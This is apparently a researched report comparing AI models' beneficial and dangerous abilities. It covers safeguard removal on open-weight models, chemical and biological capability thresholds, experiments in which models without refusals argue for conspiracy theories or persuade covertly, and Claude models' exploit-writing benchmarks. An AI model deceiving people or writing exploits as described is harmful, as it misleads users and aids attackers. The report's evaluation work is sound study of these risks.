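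Safeguards can also lower helpfulness scores. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). paddo's blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

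Subtracting a model's highest achievable danger score from its helpfulness score in everyday use distorts the measured gap between its beneficial and dangerous abilities. The figures in this table are invented.

| Conditions | Explanation | Exploit writing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at their best, safeguards off | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Both as ordinary users meet them | 75% | 5% | 70 points |
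| Explanation in ordinary use, exploit writing at its best | 75% | 60% | 15 points |

The 20-point gap describes what the model can do, and the 70-point gap describes what the public can get from it. The mixed gap of 15 points describes neither, and tighter safeguards can shrink it. Suppose they leave ordinary users with 70% on explanation and 1% on exploit writing. The public then has less access to the dangerous ability, but the mixed gap falls from 15 points to 10. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing both abilities under both sets of conditions.

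### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure how much of a model's dangerous capability its safeguards hold back. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't control what people do to a model they have downloaded. The researchers estimate effective dangerous capability as

E = accuracy × compliance,

where accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it agrees to answer. The safety gap is E without safeguards minus E with them.

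The tests covered Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and was much the same with and without safeguards. Compliance was usually below 5% with safeguards and as high as 95% without them. If those rates applied at every size, the safety gap would be 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.05), or about 0.50, for the smallest model and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest. The measured gap also widened with size, in both Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, another family of open-weight models. With safeguards on, E stayed below 0.05 for most Llama models, so someone who tested only the released versions would have missed the widening gap.

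The measure is rough. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing but agreed to everything would score about 0.25. Correcting for guessing would lower the smallest and largest models' scores from 55% and 85% to 40% and 80%, so measured knowledge would double between them instead of rising by about half. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that WMDP questions are harmless. If models are worse at answering truly dangerous questions, E is too high.

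The safety gap is small for a model that knows little, but also for a knowledgeable model whose safeguards barely work. Llama-3.3-70B complied with many more dangerous requests than the other original models, which by itself narrows its gap. Readers therefore need both values of E and the difference between them. Neither value includes beneficial abilities, so the safety gap measures how safeguards affect access, not how far a model's helpful abilities are ahead of its harmful ones.

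### Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Developers use results like these to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of danger that calls for stronger protections. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
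- **CB-2** concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can take the place of the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing them. A well-funded team could then do with the model what would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

Both definitions describe what people could do with the model, while most of the tests produce scores. Connecting the two takes judgement.

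In July 2026 Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having crossed the CB-1 threshold but not the higher one. It said that it was difficult to be fully confident whether a model had crossed CB-1, but Opus 5 was broadly more capable than models such as Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had already treated as having crossed it as a precaution. The test results were mostly consistent with this decision. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 mark that Anthropic considers notable. On a test of getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, it succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens, short of the 10 that would indicate a low level of concern. Being too cautious here has little downside, since Anthropic already had the matching protections, including classifiers and security against theft of the weights.

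The CB-2 decision relied more on comparison with another model. On automated tests related to novel weapons, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. On one of these tests, a sequence design task that 57 specialists had also attempted, Opus 5's average result was better than the results of three-quarters of the specialists. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field and that Opus 5 was below CB-2.

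Its main published evidence was a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would attach to one target and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. In one attempt it gave up on telling the two targets apart and produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced nothing. Anthropic says Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work, a weakness that would also limit it as a substitute for an expert.

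There were only three runs, and the snapshot tested was not the finished model. Poor elicitation may also have contributed to the failure. A model that spends hours on needless checks might do better with firmer instructions or a supervisor who interrupts it, and a well-funded team could provide both. Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming or uplift trials on Opus 5, reasoning that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5. It therefore used the comparison both to justify skipping the most realistic tests and to support the verdict. Being weaker than Mythos 5 would put Opus 5 below CB-2 only if Mythos 5 was itself below CB-2.

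Later decisions followed a similar pattern. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Three weeks later, it judged that Opus 5.5 also fell short, partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. A series of such comparisons can miss a large total change, because each model only needs to resemble the one before it.

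Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is also below the CB-2 threshold, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put it above. He doubts that this method will identify in advance the model that does cross the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the company's policy changes, so assessments from different months may not use exactly the same standard.

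## Persuasion: one skill that serves truth and falsehood

Persuasion is one of the few abilities whose helpful and harmful uses researchers can measure in the same experiment. This lets them express the gap between the two as the ratio of the helpful effect to the harmful one. A ratio above 1 means the model is better at leading people towards the truth than away from it.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

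In four experiments reported in 2026, researchers took this approach with conspiracy theories. People named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 then discussed the theory by text with a language model instructed to argue either that it was true or that it was false. Afterward, they rated their belief again.

The first three experiments had 2,724 American participants and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the first, the researchers used a version trained not to refuse and told it that it could invent evidence. On average, the model raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The ratio of helpful to harmful effect was 12.1/13.7, or 0.88, although the researchers found no reliable difference between the two effects. The standard model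 did about the same in the second experiment, so OpenAI's safeguards gave little protection against this use.

Although the average changes in belief were similar, arguments against a theory produced more of the very large changes. An average fall of 12 points can mean that everyone's belief fell by 12, or that a quarter of the people's fell by 48 and the rest did not change. If people act on a theory only when they firmly believe it, a few large changes may matter more than many small ones.

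The researchers could also undo the harm with a second conversation, in which a new instance of GPT-4o read the transcript of the first and rebutted its false claims. Participants who had heard the case for a theory typically ended up believing it less than they had at the start. But this correction came immediately and addressed exactly what each person had heard, which rarely happens outside an experiment.

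### What an instruction to be accurate changed

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate arguments, whether it was arguing for or against a conspiracy theory. Its arguments against conspiracy theories worked as well as before, but its arguments for them became much less persuasive.

One reason is that the model sometimes failed to argue for the theory it was told to support. In 14.8% of the conversations with that instruction, it made no real attempt to do so, and often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points across this 14.8%. When the model did argue for the theory, belief rose by about 7.8 points, only 57% of the rise produced by the version without refusals. The average over all the conversations is therefore a rise of about 4.5 points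 (0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4).

| GPT-4o | Fall in belief when arguing against | Rise in belief when arguing for | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed, free to invent evidence | 12.1 | 13.7 | 0.88 |
| Told to be accurate, all conversations | 11 to 12 | about 4.5 | about 2.5 |
| Told to be accurate, only conversations where it would argue either side | about 10.9 | about 7.8 | about 1.4 |

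The figures for the accurate model are estimated from the reported percentages and differences. In the comparison behind the last row, arguing against a theory had an effect 3.1 points larger than arguing for one. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 0.1 to 6.1 points, so the ratio could be from about 1.0 to 1.8. The evidence that accuracy helps the true side is therefore much stronger when it includes the conversations in which the model changed sides.

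The researchers ran the experiments separately instead of randomly assigning people to a model with or without the accuracy instruction. Participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. Age is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because the arguments against conspiracy theories worked equally well in all three experiments.

The model could also mislead people with accurate claims. Most of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate even when it was free to lie, but it could choose suggestive facts and leave out their context. For example, a fact-checker who examined each sentence would find no error if a model truthfully reported that a drug company had settled several lawsuits but didn't mention that they were about a different drug.

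### Results for newer models

Someone who wants to mislead people will not tell a model to be accurate, so the instruction is useful mainly as a guide to what developers could build into their models. In the fourth experiment, the researchers had 1,272 people each talk with one of four newer models. They left each developer's safeguards in place but again allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Fall in belief when arguing against | Rise in belief when arguing for | Ratio | False claims when arguing for |
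|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 0.74 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 0.89 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 1.57 | 88.6% |

The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead. When told to argue for the conspiracy theory, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations, and only 3.6% of its claims across all these conversations were false. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points, so a person who tried to spread a conspiracy theory with GPT-5.2 would on average have reduced belief in it.

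This result reflects GPT-5.2's propensity to argue for falsehoods, not its capability. Nobody in the experiment removed its refusals, and without them it might argue for falsehoods as well as the other models. The result does show that a developer can release a very capable model that resists this use by default.

The ratio also depends on the outcome the researchers measure. They asked participants to write a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against a theory, the share of people willing to post against it rose by 22.2 percentage points. After hearing the case for one, the share willing to post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately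 believe, although none of these posts were published.

Conspiracy theories are only a stand-in for false claims in general. Many are decades old, and the web text that models learn from is full of rebuttals of them. A new rumour about a local politician might have no rebuttal, which could make the true side weaker. Some of the theories are also not clearly false. One common topic was the theory that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory, and a model that argued against it was not necessarily leading people towards the truth. The participants were also undecided at the start, so the results may not apply to firm believers or sceptics.

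### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of where persuasive ability comes from. In the study, 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared participants' views with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

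Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points, more than the roughly 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose, using a reward model, which is a second model that scores the first one's replies:

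1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the person's belief would change.
2. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
3. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

This method leaves the persuading model unchanged and only chooses among its replies. It added 2.3 points to the effect of open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% overall. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from choosing among replies, possibly because the candidates were too alike for the choice to matter. The greater concern is therefore that people with modest resources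 could make a small open-weight model persuasive and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones.

Simple instructions also made the model more persuasive. The researchers compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective was telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

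The more factual claims a model made, the more it persuaded people, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. But more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than an older version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Only 62% of its claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

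Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive models, prompts and training would raise the persuasive effect to 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. The model would make 22.1 factual claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and the share of inaccurate claims would rise from 16.0% to 29.7%. People would therefore hear about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7.

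### Whether persuasion has to cost accuracy

Most of the evidence suggests that false claims are not what makes these models persuasive, so a developer probably doesn't have to choose between a persuasive model and an accurate one. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to make things up, it did not become more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found that, among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive.

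Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in open-weight models. Fine-tuning the same models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised it by 4.9 points and left persuasiveness about the same. The reward model scored only the expected change in belief, so a true claim and an equally convincing false one would get the same score. Accuracy probably fell because the methods encouraged models to make more claims but not to check them.

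In the experiments with conspiracy theories, telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less persuasive when it argued for a theory but no less persuasive when it argued against one, probably because more accurate facts count against the theories than for them. Accuracy may therefore reduce persuasion mainly when the evidence is against the claim, which is when most people would want it to. The political issues were different, because questions about taxes or housing usually have real evidence on both sides. An accuracy requirement might reduce persuasion only a little there, but a developer would have to test that by training a model with a reward for persuasion and a penalty for false claims.

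### AI against expert persuaders

Listeners seem to be bad at noticing when a model makes things up, so they probably provide little protection against it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated with changes of opinion about as strongly as accurate ones. Any advantage for truth over falsehood therefore has to come mostly from the model and whoever controls it.

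The AI models were clearly more persuasive than every group of people. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than the models. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved it by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the models.

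Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims than before, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to about the same length and speed as the debaters, the models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and were no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. This fits the 2025 finding that the number of claims matters most. A limit on length or speed would therefore make a model less persuasive without reducing its knowledge, but it would also weaken honest explanations.

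The advantage extended to a small decision about real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change most people's views permanently, but these experiments did not test repeated conversations.

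### Covert persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's minds without announcing the subject. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

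Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. In another group, one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

The chatbot's main difficulty was finding a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site when they saw how rarely the subject came up. This rarity only partly explains the small effect, because the estimate was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did receive a persuasive message. The chatbot's remarks on basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation,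 compared with 212 in the open conversation, so it had little room for the facts that make models persuasive.

People also rated the chatbot as somewhat more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would risk losing more users.

Even a small effect could matter in a close election, and a determined company might still achieve a larger one than Velez and colleagues did. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, kept them deliberately mild and did not train it to persuade. They also tested a policy opinion rather than a false claim, so their results don't give a ratio of helpful to harmful effect.

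These results suggest that honest persuasion has a practical advantage because it does not need to be hidden. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a conspiracy theory is true has already started the kind of long, factual conversation in which models are most persuasive. A chatbot that has to conceal its aim loses most of that effect unless the user happens to raise the right subject, in which case it could argue for a false claim at length without seeming out of place. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. They add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and so among the hardest to persuade.

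## Finding software flaws and exploiting them: the case of Claude Opus 5

Breaking into a computer takes at least two skills, unlike persuasion, where arguing for a truth and arguing for a falsehood take much the same skill. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit for it. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, so a model that could find them but not exploit them would help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, partly fit this profile.

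### From a flaw to a working attack

The first sign of a flaw is often a crash. An unusual input makes a program read or write the wrong part of memory, and the program stops. A crash alone usually does limited harm, and many crashes never lead to an attack. To turn a crash into an attack, someone has to control what goes wrong, get past modern systems' protections against such attacks, and make the program carry out new instructions.

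For a defender, finding the flaw is often most of the work. A programmer who knows where a program mishandles memory can usually repair it without working out how an attacker could exploit it, and one repair protects everyone who installs the update. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could abuse) in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

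Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to write exploits for the flaws the model had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. It succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

Finding flaws is still dual-use, because anyone can read open-source code, and attackers can search it with the same model as the maintainers. An attacker may need only one serious flaw, so the maintainers have to fix them all. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and computers remain exposed until they're updated. If models find flaws faster than maintainers can repair them, the number of known but unrepaired flaws will grow.

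Who benefits also depends on the form of the program. Defenders usually have the source code, the text that programmers write. Attackers often have only the compiled binary, the machine-readable file that a company distributes. Anthropic therefore lets all users of Opus 5 look for flaws in source code but blocks searches of binaries. Mowshowitz observes in *Claude Opus 5* that this favours companies that share only their binaries.

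Exploit writing also has defensive uses, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is serious and needs fixing soon. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that finds flaws, exploits them and writes repairs. In one run, reported in November 2026, it validated 948 flaws in Linux that would let someone with limited access to a computer gain more, and generated a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. Holding back a model's ability to write exploits would make it less useful to defenders for this kind of work.

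### What Anthropic trained and what it left out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, or lower them more than its other abilities. The statement did not describe the methods or quantify their effect. Anthropic said Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities were less advanced than those of Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, but Opus 4.7 was also less capable in general.

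Anthropic described a simpler approach for Opus 5. The company said it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks and attributed whatever skill the model had to general improvements. It had said much the same of Sonnet 5, an earlier and weaker model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short*, Anthropic presented the gap between Opus 5's skill at finding flaws and its skill at exploiting them as deliberate.

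Leaving out training tasks is a weaker step than removing knowledge. Opus 5 still learned from public web text, which includes much writing about computer security. It also trained heavily on programming, and being able to trace why a complicated program fails is part of the skill needed to write an exploit.

It is less clear whether Anthropic took the same approach with Opus 5.5, released in September. Anthropic did not repeat the statement about leaving out cyber tasks in its summary of that model's cyber results, so Opus 5.5 can't serve as a second example.

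### Results for three models

Anthropic tested Opus 5 with its safeguards off and compared it with Opus 4.8 (the previous Opus model) and Mythos 5 (the company's strongest model at the time). The last column of this table is the Opus 5 result divided by the Mythos 5 result.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 as a share of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 0.99 |
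| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| Firefox 147, trials with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 0.97 |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 | 0.59 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 0.75 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 0.72 |

OSS-Fuzz is the only one of the four that measures both finding and exploiting flaws in the same runs. It has about 830 targets from 228 open-source projects. For each target, the model gets a fully patched program and an entry point for inputs, with no hint about where a flaw might be. Causing a memory crash earns 0.2 points, and higher scores require more control over the program, up to 1.0 for taking over what the program does next. "Any success" therefore means finding a flaw that at least crashes the program.

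In the Firefox test, the model starts with crashes in 50 categories that Opus 4.6 had already found, and has five attempts at each category. It has to choose a promising crash and develop it into an exploit that copies a secret file. The test leaves out some of Firefox's main defences, so a successful exploit would not by itself break into a Firefox user's computer.

ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, with many of the engine's protections switched on. The model receives the flawed version and the patch that fixes it, much as an attacker would after an update was released. The benchmark divides a complete exploit into 16 steps and checks each one automatically. Anthropic tested the model on each flaw ten times. In half of those runs, the model received a message to keep trying if it stopped early.

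CyScenarioBench, made by the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an operation with many dependent stages and recover from its mistakes. Anthropic used nine of the benchmark's challenges, which are set in simulated networks with defensive monitoring and simulated employees.

### Close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws

On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found flaws in 99% as many targets as Mythos 5 but completed 31% as many exploits. This difference shows that beneficial and dangerous abilities don't always rise by the same amount.

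On Firefox, Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at gaining at least partial control, but much worse at going on to a complete exploit. It gained at least partial control in 218 trials and completed an exploit in 131 of them (60%). Mythos 5 completed an exploit in 221 of the 225 trials where it gained at least partial control (98%), and Opus 4.8 in 22 of 172 (13%). These figures come from far more successes than the 4 and 13 on OSS-Fuzz, so they are better evidence of a weakness in exploit writing.

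Opus 5 and Mythos 5 seemed about equally capable overall. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. If their general capability is equal, something else must explain why Opus 5 writes far fewer exploits.

Training is a plausible explanation for the gap between the two skills. Finding flaws in source code is close to ordinary code review, so a model that learns to write and repair software will get much of that skill without any security training. Writing exploits depends more on specialised techniques that most programmers never use. Leaving cyber tasks out of training could therefore greatly weaken a model's ability to write exploits with little effect on its ability to find flaws, which is roughly the profile Opus 5 had. The comparison with Mythos 5 is therefore the main evidence in favour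 of shaping.

### Exploit writing rose anyway

Opus 5 looks much less restrained than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May 2026, eight weeks before its report on Opus 5. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, successful Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131, about sixfold, and complete exploits on ExploitBench from 2 to 99, about fiftyfold. The share of OSS-Fuzz targets in which the model found a flaw only doubled.

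The fiftyfold rise partly reflects the choice of measure. When the model was encouraged to keep trying, the average number of ExploitBench steps completed rose from 5.56 to 10.14 out of 16, an increase of about 80%. A complete exploit requires every step to work, so a moderate improvement at each step can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does. An attacker gains more from finished exploits than from nearly finished ones, so the count of complete exploits is a better measure of the danger.

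Opus 5 closed 99% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz targets (40.9 of 41.5 percentage points). It closed 31% of the gap on complete OSS-Fuzz exploits, 41% on CyScenarioBench, 55% on Firefox exploits and 75% on ExploitBench. Exploit skill still grew, though leaving out cyber training may have slowed its growth relative to skill at finding flaws.

Sonnet 5 is further evidence that models without cyber training can differ widely in cyber skill. Anthropic described its training in nearly the same terms as Opus 5's, yet Sonnet 5 completed no exploits on ExploitBench, while Opus 5 completed 99. General ability made the difference between an almost harmless model and a quite dangerous one, which fits the strong general factor found across models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute draws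 a similar conclusion from its own tests. The institute sees attack skill increasingly emerging as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy.

The rise in scores from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may be slightly exaggerated, because Opus 4.8 may have inherited some of the reductions that Anthropic tried in Opus 4.7. If it did, its scores were artificially low, and part of the rise came from dropping those reductions. Active reduction would then look more effective, and simple omission less effective.

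### Other explanations for the weakness in exploits

Nobody has published results for a version of Opus 5 that was trained on cyber tasks but was otherwise identical. Comparing it with the released model would show how many exploits were prevented by leaving out that training. The case for shaping would be strong if the cyber-trained version matched Mythos 5 on exploits, but if it did no better than the released model, leaving out the training would have made no difference. Mythos 5 is a poor substitute for this version because it differs from Opus 5 in more than one respect.

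How strongly the comparison supports shaping also depends on how much targeted cyber training Anthropic gave Mythos 5. If it gave none, the lack of such training in Opus 5 can't explain why Opus 5 wrote fewer exploits.

Models may simply learn to find flaws before they learn to exploit them. Opus 4.6 found serious flaws in Firefox but could exploit hardly any of them, at a time when Anthropic had not yet reported any attempt to reduce cyber abilities. Mythos Preview later produced working exploits 181 times in the same experiment. Opus 5 may have been at an intermediate stage that every improving model passes through, with or without cyber training.

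The equal scores on the general index count against this explanation, but not decisively. The uncertainty ranges around the two scores are eight and nine points wide, so the models could still differ in strength. An index can also miss a weakness that matters especially for exploits, such as trouble with very long tasks. Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work in Anthropic's 24-hour protein design experiment. A similar pattern appeared on ExploitGym, where models try to exploit 869 known flaws within a time limit. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 with two hours per flaw but fell behind with six.

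ExploitGym scores are also an imperfect way to compare models, because in Anthropic's runs each model judged whether its own exploits counted. A strict model could score lower than a lenient one that wrote equally good exploits. The benchmark needs a judge because a model sometimes breaks into the program through a different flaw from the one it was given.

### A possible ceiling on the finding score

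The ratio of 0.99 may depend more on OSS-Fuzz than on Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September, found flaws in 78.7% of the targets, slightly fewer than Opus 5 or Mythos 5, but completed 17 exploits, more than either. The three models differ in exploit skill, yet they scored within 1.3 points of one another at finding flaws. Perhaps the remaining fifth of the targets have no flaw that any of these models could find under the test's conditions.

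Opus 5 completed 4 exploits on 830 targets and Mythos 5 completed 13, a difference of 1.19 in log-odds. If finding and exploiting flaws depended on a single ability, and a given gain in it raised the log-odds of success equally for both, Opus 5 should have found flaws in roughly 55% of the targets. It found them in 79.4%, so the single-ability explanation fails badly if finding scores could have gone higher. But if they stop at about 80%, both models could be at the limit, and Mythos 5 could be much better at finding flaws without the results showing it.

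Later models may still have been improving at finding flaws. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the November model as better at discovering vulnerabilities. A harder test, with targets that even the best models often fail on, would show whether Opus 5 matched Mythos 5.

The Firefox test can't fill this gap because it supplies the crashes, so a model can do well on it without discovering anything. The partial scores measure how well a model chooses a crash and begins to develop it, which is an early part of exploitation. Anthropic nonetheless interprets the similar shares of trials with at least partial control, 87.2% and 90.0%, as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities.

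Small numbers add to the uncertainty. Two equally skilled models that produced 17 complete OSS-Fuzz exploits between them would split them at least as unevenly as 4 to 13 about 5% of the time. A 95% interval for the ratio of 0.31 runs from about 0.07 to 1.0. CyScenarioBench is also small, with only nine challenges. The Firefox test has larger counts, but its 250 trials aren't independent. A model may choose the same few promising crashes repeatedly, so a single technique that Mythos 5 knew and Opus 5 did not could account for dozens of exploits.

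### Attacks that need no new exploit

An attacker can often get into a network without writing a new exploit, by using unpatched software, an insecure setting or a reused password. The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated networks with weaknesses of this kind, called cyber ranges, and tested an early version of Opus 5 on three of them. In results that Anthropic published, the institute judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview to be similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they had gained initial access.

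Opus 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts. On a second simulated network, which had some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5. On a third, which imitates an industrial control system, it got further on average than Mythos 5 but never finished. The networks were small and no defenders responded to the attacks, so the results don't show that Opus 5 could break into a well-run company.

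Opus 5's weakness in exploit writing protects against only some kinds of attack. An attack on an up-to-date browser requires new exploits, and Opus 5 was noticeably worse at these than Mythos 5. Attacks on neglected networks depend more on patience, planning and ordinary technical knowledge, which a developer can't easily leave out of a model whose customers want it to manage their computer systems. CyScenarioBench also tests long operations, and Opus 5 solved fewer of its challenges than Mythos 5 did, so its disadvantage varies with the kind of attack.

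### Two months later

The next Opus model, Opus 5.5, did not have this weakness, whatever its cause. Anthropic reports that it equalled or surpassed both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its September report. Mythos 5.1 had produced complete exploits in 245 of 250 Firefox trials and 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs, compared with 131 and 99 for Opus 5. Anthropic also described Opus 5.5 as a major improvement on Opus 5 in general.

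If Anthropic again left out cyber training, general progress made up for the omission within two months. If it included that training, Opus 5.5 shows only that a developer can abandon the approach from one release to the next. Either way, defenders had about 60 days in which the newest Opus model was close to the company's best at finding flaws, as far as OSS-Fuzz could measure, but clearly behind it at exploiting them. That is long enough to fix some flaws before the release of models that are better at writing exploits, but too short for the many organisations that take months to install updates.

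## Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

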